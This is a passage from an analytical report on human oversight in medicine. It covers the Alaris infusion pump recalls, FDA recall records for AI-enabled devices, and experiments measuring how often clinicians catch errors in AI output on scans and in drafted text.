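| Drip chamber | Watch the drops in the tubing before leaving the room | Reveal it after the infusion has started |
| Warning label | Read the reminder to verify the settings and the flow | Prompt the other checks |

All six are information for safety, the third rank, because the pump worked the same way whether or not anyone followed them. The beeps rank below alarms, which are in the second rank, because the pump beeped for every digit, right or wrong, and the nurse had to notice an extra beep. The double check was the most demanding of the six because it required a second person, but it applied only to some drugs and the pump would start without it.

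The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) added a measure from the second rank. VA (2006) told its hospitals to enforce the use of Guardrails, software that compares a programmed dose with limits for that drug, and to consider buying it for areas that used high-risk medications. The software can catch a dose that is far too high even if the nurse has missed it. However, the nurse had to select the drug through the Guardrails menu each time, and the software would not catch a doubled digit if the resulting dose stayed within the limits.

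The five steps overlapped, so they gave less protection than five independent checks would. Suppose that listening, checking the screen and watching the drip chamber would each catch half of all double entries. If these three checks were independent, 25 of every 200 double entries would escape all of them and lead to wrong infusions. But the same nurse performs all three within a few minutes, and an interruption or a rush can spoil them together. If they all caught the same half, 100 would escape. FDA's recall notice includes no estimate of how many double entries the steps would catch.

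### Why FDA left the pumps in hospitals

FDA said it believed hospitals could use the Alaris pumps safely by following the company's instructions. It acknowledged that the "additional diligence" this required was "not ideal" in a busy hospital, and said that hospitals with other pumps might prefer to use those. FDA left the decision to each hospital instead of ordering the pumps' removal, because some hospitals relied heavily on the model and had no replacements, and removing it could have caused a shortage.

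This was a reasonable comparison of risks. A hospital without enough pumps may have to regulate some infusions by hand, which is less precise, or delay treatment. For those patients, a faulty pump could well be safer if the nurse knows about the fault.

FDA treated pumps that had not yet left the factory differently. US Marshals seized about 1,300 of them on August 25 at FDA's request, to keep them off the market until the company had corrected the problem. Cardinal Health (2007) reported that about 140,000 pumps had been distributed worldwide over the previous 12 years. The company could have shipped the seized pumps with the same warning label and instructions. But no patient depended on them yet, so FDA had no shortage to weigh against the defect.

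The seizure reflected Alaris's compliance record as well as a judgment about warning labels. FDA had sent the company warning letters about manufacturing violations in 1998 and 1999, and an inspection in February 2006 had found more. FDA might have treated a company with a better record more leniently.

Cardinal Health was more confident than FDA that nurses could catch the errors. In a question-and-answer sheet that VA attached to its alert, the company wrote that proper verification before the infusion could avoid the problem and that it knew of no patient harmed as a direct result. FDAnews' *Cardinal Stops Production of Defective Drug Pump* (2006), which credits the outlet News Inferno, links the keypad to at least two deaths but gives no details.

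Harm from key bounce would be hard to count in any case. If a nurse missed the extra digit, an investigator would find a pump set to 44 and a nurse who had pressed the start button, which looks just like a typing mistake. The recall letter might even make the nurse look more at fault, since it told staff to check every setting. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reproduced the letter and the label on a slide with a fitting title, AHRQ's *Human Error?*

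### The permanent correction

In February 2007 Cardinal Health's pump subsidiary and three of its executives accepted a consent decree, a court order agreed between the parties, without admitting the government's allegations. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Consent Decree for Condemnation and Permanent Injunction* barred the company from making or selling SE pumps for the US market until it met a series of conditions. One was an inspection by an independent expert, who had to evaluate the company's search for the root cause of key bounce and its steps to correct it. Kram (2007) reported in *Cardinal Health 303, Inc. Signs Consent Decree With FDA* that the company also had to submit a plan for correcting the pumps already in use.

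Meanwhile, the company could keep repairing other faults in customers' pumps. The company had to attach the warning label to any pump that came in without one, and return each pump with a notice saying it had not fixed the key bounce. These duties ended for each pump once the company fixed its key bounce, so the label was a temporary measure until that repair.

The recall lasted almost four years. FDA inspected the company again in early 2008 and alleged violations involving another of its pumps, the Alaris System. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's 2009 *Amended Consent Decree for Condemnation and Permanent Injunction* extended the order to all the company's infusion pumps and kept the labeling rule for SE pumps that still had the fault. In January 2010 CareFusion, formerly Cardinal Health's pump business, announced that FDA had lifted the ban on making and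 selling the SE. The recall ended on July 6, 2010, according to FDA data copied in *Recall of Alaris SE Pump (formerly Signature Edition Infusion Pump)*, a page from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

FDA also asked for very different evidence for the two remedies. It would not clear the corrected keypad until the company had validated the new design, documented the tests and submitted the results. The instructions went out within days of the start of the recall, and FDA's notices mention no test of whether nurses could follow them or how many double entries they would catch. There may be no time for such a test in an emergency, but the label stayed in use for years, long enough to run one.

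Instructions to users can also be needed only briefly, until the device is fixed. According to Medtech Insight's *Alaris infusion pump recall* (2009), users of other Alaris pumps received instructions for avoiding overdoses in June 2009, FDA cleared a software update in July, and the company planned to supply it within 60 days. The company set aside $18 million and expected the whole correction could take a year.

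### FDA's review of 56,000 reports

Key bounce was one of many problems with infusion pumps in those years. From 2005 through 2009, FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with the pumps, including injuries and deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, according to the agency's *White Paper* (2010). Of those recalls, 14 were Class I and 70 were Class II, the next most serious kind. The problems occurred across manufacturers and types of pump.

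FDA accepted that user error may have caused some of the events, but it found that many were related to deficiencies in design and engineering. These deficiencies can cause harm directly or contribute to user error. FDA gives the example of a screen that does not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If a nurse enters 154 for a patient who weighs 154 pounds and the pump treats the number as kilograms, it will deliver a drug dosed by weight at 2.2 times the correct rate. A report could accurately blame the nurse for entering the wrong weight, but the next nurse would still have to use the same screen.

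Other pumps failed to sound alarms when something went wrong, or sounded them when nothing had, so staff could not rely on the alarms. FDA cited another key bounce, in which one press of the zero key registered as two zeros, and classed it as a software defect.

The paper is better evidence that design causes errors than of how often it does. FDA gives no breakdown of the 56,000 reports, so readers can't convert "many" into a percentage. They also can't calculate an accident rate from the reports, because hospitals don't report every event and a report doesn't prove that the pump was at fault. US hospitals and other healthcare facilities had more than two million external infusion pumps in 2006 and used them constantly.

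FDA concluded that dealing with failures case by case had "not been adequate". It proposed requiring manufacturers to provide more design and engineering information before sale and to run tests suited to where the pump would be used, such as a hospital or a home. It also offered to check manufacturers' code for errors. For pumps already in use, it launched a website describing common problems and what staff and patients could do about them. As in the Alaris SE recall, FDA relied on informing users mainly for existing pumps and wanted new ones to be better designed.

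### The 2020 recall of the BD Alaris System

The Alaris System, which had drawn FDA's attention in 2008, was the subject of a much larger recall 12 years later. Its manufacturer by then was Becton, Dickinson and Company (BD), which had bought CareFusion. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall BD Alaris System with Guardrails Suite MX* (2020) covers about 870,000 devices worldwide. It lists five problems, each with an instruction for staff to follow until BD could update the software:

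| Problem | Interim instruction |
|---|---|
| A system error stops staff from changing the settings | During a critical infusion, let the pump run while someone fetches a replacement, or restart and reprogram it |
| The pump may not deliver the slow flow that keeps a vein open when staff program a delay | Do not use the delay options if the patient needs that flow |
| The low-battery alarm may fail and the infusion may stop | Keep the pump plugged in whenever possible |
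| Staff may not notice the alarm at the end of an infusion | Check the alarm volume and turn it up |
| Staff may enter the wrong drug concentration by hand | Enter a concentration by hand only if the drug's label matches none of the choices on the screen |

The last problem is a data-entry error, which BD described as a use error. Yet FDA's record lists "Device Design" as the cause of the recall. That entry covers all five problems, and FDA can revise it until the recall ends, so it isn't a specific finding about the concentration errors. But it does show that FDA can attribute a recall to design even when users' typing mistakes are among the reasons for it. MedWrench's *Becton Dickinson (BD) CareFusion 303 Inc. Recalls Alaris System Infusion Pumps* (2020), a repost of FDA's notice, reports 55 injuries and one death for the five problems combined.

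Most of these instructions are also better than those for the Alaris SE, although they too belong to the third rank. Staff still have to remember the instruction, but they don't have to spot the fault as it happens. For example, a nurse who keeps the pump plugged in doesn't have to notice a low battery, and one who picks the concentration from a list can't mistype it. For an AI system, the equivalent would be to stop using it for a task it does badly, rather than tell reviewers to take extra care with that task.

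BD told customers on July 29, 2021, that a new software version was ready to fix the problems, almost 18 months after the recall began. Healthcare Purchasing News' *BD to begin remediation for BD Alaris System Software* notes that FDA had not reviewed or cleared that version. FDA cleared an updated system in July 2023, and BioWorld reported that this ended a sales halt of more than three years. During the halt, hospitals kept using their existing pumps, as they had in 2006. FDA's record lists the 2020 recall as still open.

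### From a doubled digit to a wrong AI answer

A nurse checking for key bounce has advantages over someone reviewing AI output. The nurse knows exactly what kind of error to look for, has just typed the number and remembers what it should be, and can compare the screen with a written prescription. The prescription matters most, because 44 milliliters per hour is an ordinary rate for many fluids and looks wrong only to someone who knows that the prescribed rate is 4.

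The second advantage was missing in a more recent Alaris correction. Some hospitals connect their electronic records to the pumps, so that the rate and dose appear on the pump automatically and the nurse only confirms them. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* (2025) describes a fault that could delay the transfer of these settings and cause outdated ones to appear on the pump. BD told users to check all pre-filled settings before pressing START, which the manual already required, and arranged to update the software remotely. BD had received no reports of injury or death.

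Checking a pump for an outdated setting is similar to reviewing an AI system's work. The nurse did not choose the number, and an outdated setting is likely to look plausible because it may have been correct earlier. But the nurse can compare the setting with the current order. Someone reviewing an AI system's reading of a scan, or its summary of a long medical record, usually has no correct answer to compare it with. They may have to read the scan or record themselves to be sure, which takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

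Some pump faults were invisible to nurses. In a 2007 recall of another Alaris pump, FDA warned that wrongly assembled springs could cause it to deliver too much fluid. Cardinal Health had received reports of one injury and two unconfirmed deaths. The fault was intermittent, and the pump gave no warning. Checking the screen would not have helped, because the settings were correct. An AI system can fail in a similar way if it leaves an important fact out of an otherwise accurate summary and the reviewer sees only the summary.

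Instructions can still help with invisible faults if they tell people to act on something they can see. FDA issued an alert about dropped Alaris pumps because a fall can damage internal parts without leaving a visible mark. The correction was updated instructions, and MedTech Dive reported that qualified service staff should test and inspect a dropped pump before anyone uses it again. Nurses only have to know that the pump fell, and technicians check it for damage. A hospital could apply the same idea to AI by sending every scan from an unfamiliar type of scanner to a specialist for a full reading without the system's help, whether or not the output looks wrong.

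FDA's reasoning about shortages only partly applies to AI. A hospital that has reorganized its work around an AI tool may have good reason to keep using it under closer review while the developer fixes a fault. But many hospitals could switch the tool off and have their doctors read scans as they did before, so they have less justification for relying on extra vigilance. There is even less justification for selling the faulty version to new customers with a warning, since FDA did not let Cardinal Health do that with the pumps in its factory.

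The Alaris SE also had a specific defect that engineers could correct, so the extra checks could eventually stop. Retraining an AI model may make errors rarer or change the kind of errors it makes, but it seldom eliminates them, so human review may always be necessary. In that case, review is a permanent control, and the developer can't justify a lack of evidence by saying a repair is coming.

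## What recall records of AI-enabled medical devices show

FDA publishes an entry for each recall, with a cause, and three research teams have analyzed the entries for AI-enabled devices. The listed cause is far more often the device's design than its users. If doctors often failed to catch these devices' errors, that might show up in the records, but how much one can infer about human oversight from them depends on who fills in an entry and what has to happen before one exists.

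### Who supplies each part of an entry

Manufacturers start nearly all medical device recalls. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 through 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of them, and FDA identified it in nearly all the rest. FDA formally requested one recall and ordered none.

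A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must report the action to FDA within 10 working days. FDA staff enter the details in a database, and the agency's device center decides the recall's class. The table shows the main fields of FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), an entry for heart-monitoring software from Braemar, a subsidiary of Philips.

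| Field | What the entry contains | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for recall | With an analysis step disabled, some heart recordings did not reach reviewers | Manufacturer |
| Action | A letter to customers and an offer to reprocess the recordings | Manufacturer, with FDA reviewing the plan |
| Quantity | About 130,000, with 41,282 customers | Manufacturer |
| Class | I, the most serious | FDA |
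| FDA-determined cause | Use error | FDA |

The last field is less independent than its name suggests. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the manufacturer does most of the analysis of the cause, and FDA checks that the reasoning makes sense.

### A recall in which the reviewers never saw the errors

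The Braemar software receives heart recordings from a device that patients wear at home. Cardiology technicians review the events and pass on the important ones to the doctor who ordered the monitoring. From July 2022 to July 2024, some events never reached a technician, including dangerous heart rhythms that an algorithm had identified and that met the criteria for alerting the doctor. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* reports 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem.

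FDA did not say in its notice whether the algorithm uses machine learning, but many AI products likewise pick out findings for a person to review. In this case the algorithm found the episodes, but human review failed because the technicians never received them. In the earlier formula, the detection rate for those events was zero, however skilled or careful the technicians were.

This recall's cause code, "Use error", is easy to misread. In its letter, the manufacturer describes a software configuration issue, and the entry does not record who disabled the analysis step. A count of use errors meant to find inattentive reviewers would wrongly include this recall.

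Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* notes that the correction required no software update, and Philips says the service is now working normally. Doctors had to do much of the work of finding out what they had missed. They had to log on to a website, look through a list of their patients and choose whose recordings Philips should reprocess. Philips would not contact patients. If reprocessing revealed an urgent event, the doctor would find it in a summary report instead of receiving the usual urgent notification.

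The fault lasted two years, partly because a missing event is hard to notice. A doctor who receives no alert will usually assume the patient is well. Automatically comparing the number of events received with the number reviewed could have exposed the gap much sooner. Any company that relies on human review of AI output could run the same check.

### Two studies of recorded causes

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall entries in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. The researchers grouped the recalls by the cause the manufacturer gave. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109, and delay or loss of a function for 44. The other 29 involved physical hazards, biochemical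 hazards or changes made after the device went on sale.

None of these categories covers the user's role. If a program misreads a scan and a radiologist accepts the result, the recall would most naturally fall under diagnostic error. The 109 recalls therefore show that wrong results are the most common reason for recalling these devices, but not how many of those results a doctor accepted.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) began within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share that earlier research found for devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway. Most AI-enabled devices reach the market through this pathway, in which the manufacturer shows, usually without a clinical trial, that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Part of the difference may arise because many AI products are recent, and a device on sale for 18 months cannot yet have been recalled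 in its fifth year. The 43.4% is also a share of recalls rather than of devices. Lee and colleagues estimate that 96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical testing was among the most important drivers of recalls. The study cannot establish that the lack of testing caused recalls, because companies that skip validation may differ in other ways. It also counts tests on existing patient data as validation, and companies can run those without any doctors taking part. The result does not show whether testing the human reviewer as well as the software would prevent recalls.

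Chen and colleagues used FDA's own cause codes and compared AI-enabled devices with two larger groups, all of them cleared through the 510(k) pathway:

| Recorded cause | All other devices | Software-related devices | AI-enabled devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 7% | 32% | 42% |
| Device design | 14% | 15% | 8% |
| Under investigation by the firm | 9% | 6% | 23% |
| Use error | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
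| Number of recalls | 43,100 | 9,639 | 162 |

Software design and device design account for half of the 162 AI recalls (81). Among recalls of software-related devices, the share is 47%, so by this measure AI-enabled devices fail much as other medical software does. Use error accounts for only two AI recalls, too few to tell whether the rate differs from that of other devices.

The counts could change because 37 recalls are still under investigation. But even if all 37 turned out to be use errors, the use-error total would be 39, less than half the number coded as design, and design would still predominate among recalls with a recorded cause. "Software design" is a broad label, though, that could cover a model that misses tumors, a confusing screen or a program that crashes. Only the first two have much to do with a reviewer's attention.

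### Why the counts differ

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a third study, reports fewer recalled devices, 43 of 903 (4.8%). The count comes from a dataset that Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) compiled for *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

That dataset stops at the end of August 2024, while Lee and colleagues searched the recall database in November. The later search covered 47 more devices and three more months of recalls for the older ones. These differences probably do not explain all 17 additional recalled devices, and the two teams may also have matched recall entries to devices differently. All three studies began with FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, and FDA states in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive.

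The totals of 182 and 162 count recalls, not devices. When one fault affects several products, FDA gives the event one number and each product its own recall number. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so a single fault in a component that five devices share could add five to their total. GAO counted events and would have counted that fault once. Chen and colleagues covered 878 devices cleared by March 2024 and left out devices that reached the market by routes other than 510(k).

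Any of these counts can be right for its purpose, but it would be wrong to divide 182 by 950 and report a recall rate of 19%, because 890 of the 950 devices had no recall.

### Reports of incorrect use

Ren and colleagues come closest to examining whether problems with users are associated with recalls. They recorded the kinds of problem reported for each device in FDA's adverse event database and in safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries, instead of relying on FDA's cause codes. One kind, "usage", covers failures to use the device as the manufacturer expected.

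Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%) and 31 of the 872 without one (3.6%). The raw difference is nearly elevenfold, but devices with usage reports often had other problems too. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that considers more than 30 characteristics at once and pulls weak associations toward zero. It gave a hazard ratio of 3.33, meaning that devices with a reported usage problem had their first recall at an estimated 3.33 times the rate of the others.

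The 95% credible interval around that estimate runs from 0.97 to 10.71, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The data are therefore compatible with no association between usage problems and recalls, and also with a ratio of about 10.

Most of the range lies well above 1, so it would be wrong to conclude that there is no association. Ren and colleagues count a characteristic as associated with recalls if, under their model, the ratio has at least an 80% probability of being on one side of 1, and usage problems met that test. This standard is lenient, because it accepts associations with up to a one-in-five chance of being absent or reversed. Devices with reported usage problems probably have more recalls, but these figures don't establish that incorrect use triples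 the risk.

The paper's opening summary goes further and says that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls". The data do not support "triggered", because the model records only whether anyone had reported a usage problem by August 2024. A report that came after a recall, perhaps because of the publicity, counts the same as an earlier one. "Most often" reflects a difference of one device, since 12 of the recalled devices had usage reports and 11 had software reports.

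Devices whose reports contained too little information to classify had a hazard ratio of 3.09, almost the same as for usage problems, which suggests a different explanation. An uninformative report is unlikely to cause a recall. Both kinds of report may be more common for devices that many hospitals use and watch closely, and whose faults are therefore more likely to be discovered. The model adjusts for which database a report came from, but not for how widely hospitals use each device.

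### When the remedy is a new label

A recall of iRhythm's Zio AT heart monitor involved AI. Patients wear a patch that sends recordings to software called ZEUS, which iRhythm describes as a deep-learning algorithm. The company's service passes preliminary findings to the patient's doctor, who makes the final clinical decision.

The patch stopped sending patient-triggered recordings after 100 and device-triggered recordings after 500. Notifications of serious rhythms could also be late if nobody had finished registering the patient. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0183-2023*, a copy of FDA's record of the 2022 recall, lists the remedy as a labeling update and the recalled products as a reference manual and a pamphlet.

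FDA put this recall in Class II. As in the Braemar case, the doctor was the safeguard, and the information could stop arriving even if the doctor made no error. With a better manual, doctors can learn about the limit and plan for it, but the limit stays the same. A warning from the patch as it neared the limit would have ranked above this information for safety, and removing the limit would have ranked above both.

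The danger depended on the patient, because a silent stop could do more harm to high-risk patients, who are more likely to need treatment quickly. In a warning letter of May 2023, FDA (2023) objected that iRhythm's labeling used terms such as "near real-time reporting" and "high-risk", although the device was for non-critical care. MassDevice reported that FDA also faulted the labeling for not giving doctors adequate directions about the limit. *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning* (Philpott, 2024) reports that FDA cleared design updates to the device in October 2024, but clearance alone does not mean that the limit is gone.

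### Errors that depend on a user but count as design

The cause field can also omit a reviewer's role. In 2026 GE HealthCare reported a fault in AW Server, a program for viewing medical images. A user who selected one patient could see the previous patient's scan, with no on-screen warning. FDA lists the cause as "Software design", though its entry notes that a user who missed the error could report on the wrong patient's images, which might lead to a wrong diagnosis.

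The fault was in how the program matched patients to windows, not in AI analysis, but the entry shows how FDA applies the codes. Harm required both a software failure and a user failure, and the record allows only one cause. FDA sensibly chose the software fault, which came first and which the manufacturer can fix. The same reasoning applies to almost any AI error that a doctor fails to catch. If FDA codes such cases by the first failure, "use error" will stay rare however often doctors miss AI errors. None of the 42 causes that Chen and colleagues list refers to a person failing to notice a device's error.

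FDA coded the 2020 infusion pump recall as device design too, despite the typing errors.

### Failures that never become recalls

Many failures of oversight would not produce a recall entry. FDA's *Device Recall Overview* gives the legal definition of a recall as the removal or correction of a product that FDA considers to be in violation of the law. An AI system can make mistakes without violating the law. Suppose a fracture detector is labeled as missing 10% of fractures, and it does miss 10% in practice. If radiologists come to trust it and stop catching the fractures it misses, patients are worse off, but the manufacturer has no defect to correct because the product performs as labeled.

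Some software looks for blocked arteries in the brains of stroke patients and moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue. A doctor is still supposed to read the scans it does not flag. Fierce Biotech reported that FDA had seen signs that some providers were not using these programs as intended. FDA sent health care providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, and worked with the manufacturers to make sure that providers understood what the software was for. FDA dealt with this concern about human oversight of AI by giving users information, so a search of recall causes would not find it.

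Errors that reviewers catch are even less likely to appear in recall records. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries in which a device may have played a part, but GAO notes that they do not have to report malfunctions. If a radiologist corrects a wrong AI finding before it affects the patient, the hospital has no injury to report. It may still tell the manufacturer, and enough complaints could lead to a recall, so good oversight would make the device's record look worse.

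Errors that reviewers miss may also go unreported. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumor, the patient may be diagnosed a year later at another hospital, where nobody connects the delay with the software. GAO has reported that FDA considers its own system for collecting such reports inadequate because reports are incomplete, late or never made. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues found no matching adverse event report or European safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

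The number of reported injuries is almost no help in estimating the detection rate, which is the share of an AI system's errors that human reviewers catch. Suppose a system makes 10,000 errors in a year and FDA receives 50 reports of injury. Reviewers might have missed only 100 errors, half of which led to a report, and the detection rate would be 99%. But the rate could also be as low as 50%, with 5,000 errors missed, if only one in 100 of those led to a report.

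Recall entries also don't include how often a product was used. They list the quantity in commerce, which is a poor measure of how much software is used. The Braemar entry lists a quantity of about 130,000 and, in the same field, one copy of the software. Neither number shows how many heart recordings the software processed or how many failed to reach their destination. Without those counts, nobody can tell whether a device with three recalls is more dangerous per patient than one with none, or just more widely used.

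Companies can also correct AI software without a recall. Lee and colleagues note that their study leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. If a developer improves a model after doctors complain about missed findings, the change may not appear in the database.

For these reasons, the two use errors among 162 recalls are not evidence that doctors supervise AI either well or badly. The individual entries are more informative than the totals because they describe particular ways oversight can fail. In both heart-monitor recalls, the reviewer lacked the information needed to act, a problem that a test of reviewers' attention would not have revealed.

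To estimate a detection rate from routine use, a hospital would need to log every case the AI system handled, every output a doctor changed, and the errors found later through biopsies, repeat scans or second readings. FDA does not require manufacturers to include any of these numbers in recall reports. Hospitals that keep them could calculate the rate for their own staff, but undiscovered errors would still make the result too high.

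## Clinicians checking AI output in images and in text

In some experiments, researchers show clinicians AI output that the researchers know is wrong and count how often the clinicians correct it. In several of them, clinicians caught half of the errors or fewer. But in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI found more breast cancers than radiologists without it, with far fewer readings. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things and partly because the Swedish researchers organized the reading differently.

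### Wrong suggestions on scans

Long before the current AI products, radiologists used computer-aided detection programs that marked suspicious spots on a scan. Wrong prompts from these programs led them to miss cancers they had found without the software, according to the survey of earlier research in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when the advice appears to come from AI. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed a suggested rating with each one. The radiologists believed that a newly developed AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*,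 a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

| Readers | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the detection rate for the planted errors. With good advice, the three groups performed almost equally well, so those cases alone would give a hospital no reason to prefer an experienced reader. With bad advice, the most experienced group caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, but fewer than half of the total.

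The table compares readers' ratings after wrong and right suggestions but doesn't show their ratings without a suggestion. If right suggestions improved the ratings, part of the drop comes from losing that help, and only the rest from wrong advice misleading readers. The simulated product was also wrong in 30% of the 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would probably accept.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a later experiment in which nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as a possible aneurysm, a bulge that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Among moderately experienced readers the number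 fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

The study had nine readers in all, so the last figure is weak evidence that experts are immune. Also, the errors were false alarms, which direct the reader to a specific spot to recheck. When an AI system misses an aneurysm, the reader has to search the whole scan to find it.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, used an AI model's real mistakes rather than invented ones. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states who treat patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics, heart failure, treated with diuretics, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination. Each clinician handled three cases without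 AI and then six with it, and in three of those six the model was likely to be wrong about at least one cause.

On decisions where the model was mostly wrong, clinicians working alone chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the model's predictions. Each decision was whether or not to give a treatment, so guessing at random would also have been right half the time. A clinician who gets a decision wrong alone is unlikely to correct an AI system that makes the same mistake, so even without automation bias, clinicians would probably have caught the model's errors not much more than 62% of the time.

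Two pathology studies had more favorable results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without a model called PulmoFoundation. AI assistance multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about two and a half. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 2.3%. That rate is much closer to what a working hospital might see than the 30% in the mammography experiment. Adopting a wrong answer from the model reduced a pathologist's accuracy in only 12 observations, under the researchers' strict definition.

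The 12 cases, out of 120, are those in which AI assistance made a pathologist's answer worse. They exclude cases in which the pathologist would have given the wrong answer anyway, even though those errors also reached the report. The figure is therefore good evidence that this model helped much more often than it misled, but it does not show how many of the other 108 the pathologists caught.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) used a similar measure in an online experiment. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, once independently and once with AI support. Performance improved overall with AI support. The rate of automation bias, counted as cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct independent judgment, was 7%.

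Who takes part also affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Many of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks that fit their work. When other studies did the same and still found the bias, they found much less of it. This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from online workers to hospitals, but not to discount the mammography and respiratory failure experiments, whose participants were clinicians making the kind of judgment they make at work.

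### Planted errors in text

When a language model drafts a reply to a patient, the doctor has to check it against the patient's message, the medical record and current guidelines. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors do this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies, then "sent" them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed 66.6% of these, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

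Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. In a third, the AI failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave general advice about stomach viruses to a parent whose child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors caught that error. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and one doctor caught all four.

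The error in the ketoacidosis draft was hard to see because the advice would have been reasonable for a child with a stomach virus. To catch it, the doctor had to work out a diagnosis from the parent's message instead of judging whether the reply read well. But most doctors also missed the typo, which was visible on the page.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as proof of review would overestimate how many doctors had caught the problem.

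Nineteen of the doctors found the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the system's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. These opinions were a poor guide to performance, as with the nurses who rated an infusion pump highly after struggling with it. The study had no group of doctors who wrote replies from scratch, so it cannot show how many of the same mistakes doctors would have made without the drafts. Some might well have given outdated vaccine advice anyway.

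*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested how faulty AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

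Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the sound recommendations and 76.1% with the faulty set.

The second figure averages three sound cases with three faulty ones. If the doctors did as well on the sound cases as the comparison group, they were right in about 62% of the faulty ones, which is higher than the detection rate in the message experiment. But some doctors in the trial never consulted the AI and so never saw its wrong advice. The rate among those who read the advice was probably lower. As in the mammography experiment, the comparison was with good advice, and the trial had no group without AI.

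GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones make fewer mistakes of this kind, so doctors will see wrong advice less often. The trial's result does not depend on how often the model errs, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and measured how the doctors responded.

Experience also affects how clinicians respond to AI-generated text. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models made less experienced doctors significantly better at diagnosing rare blood diseases, but specialists did not improve. Biased lists greatly reduced the benefit. The doctors who gain most from an AI system may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

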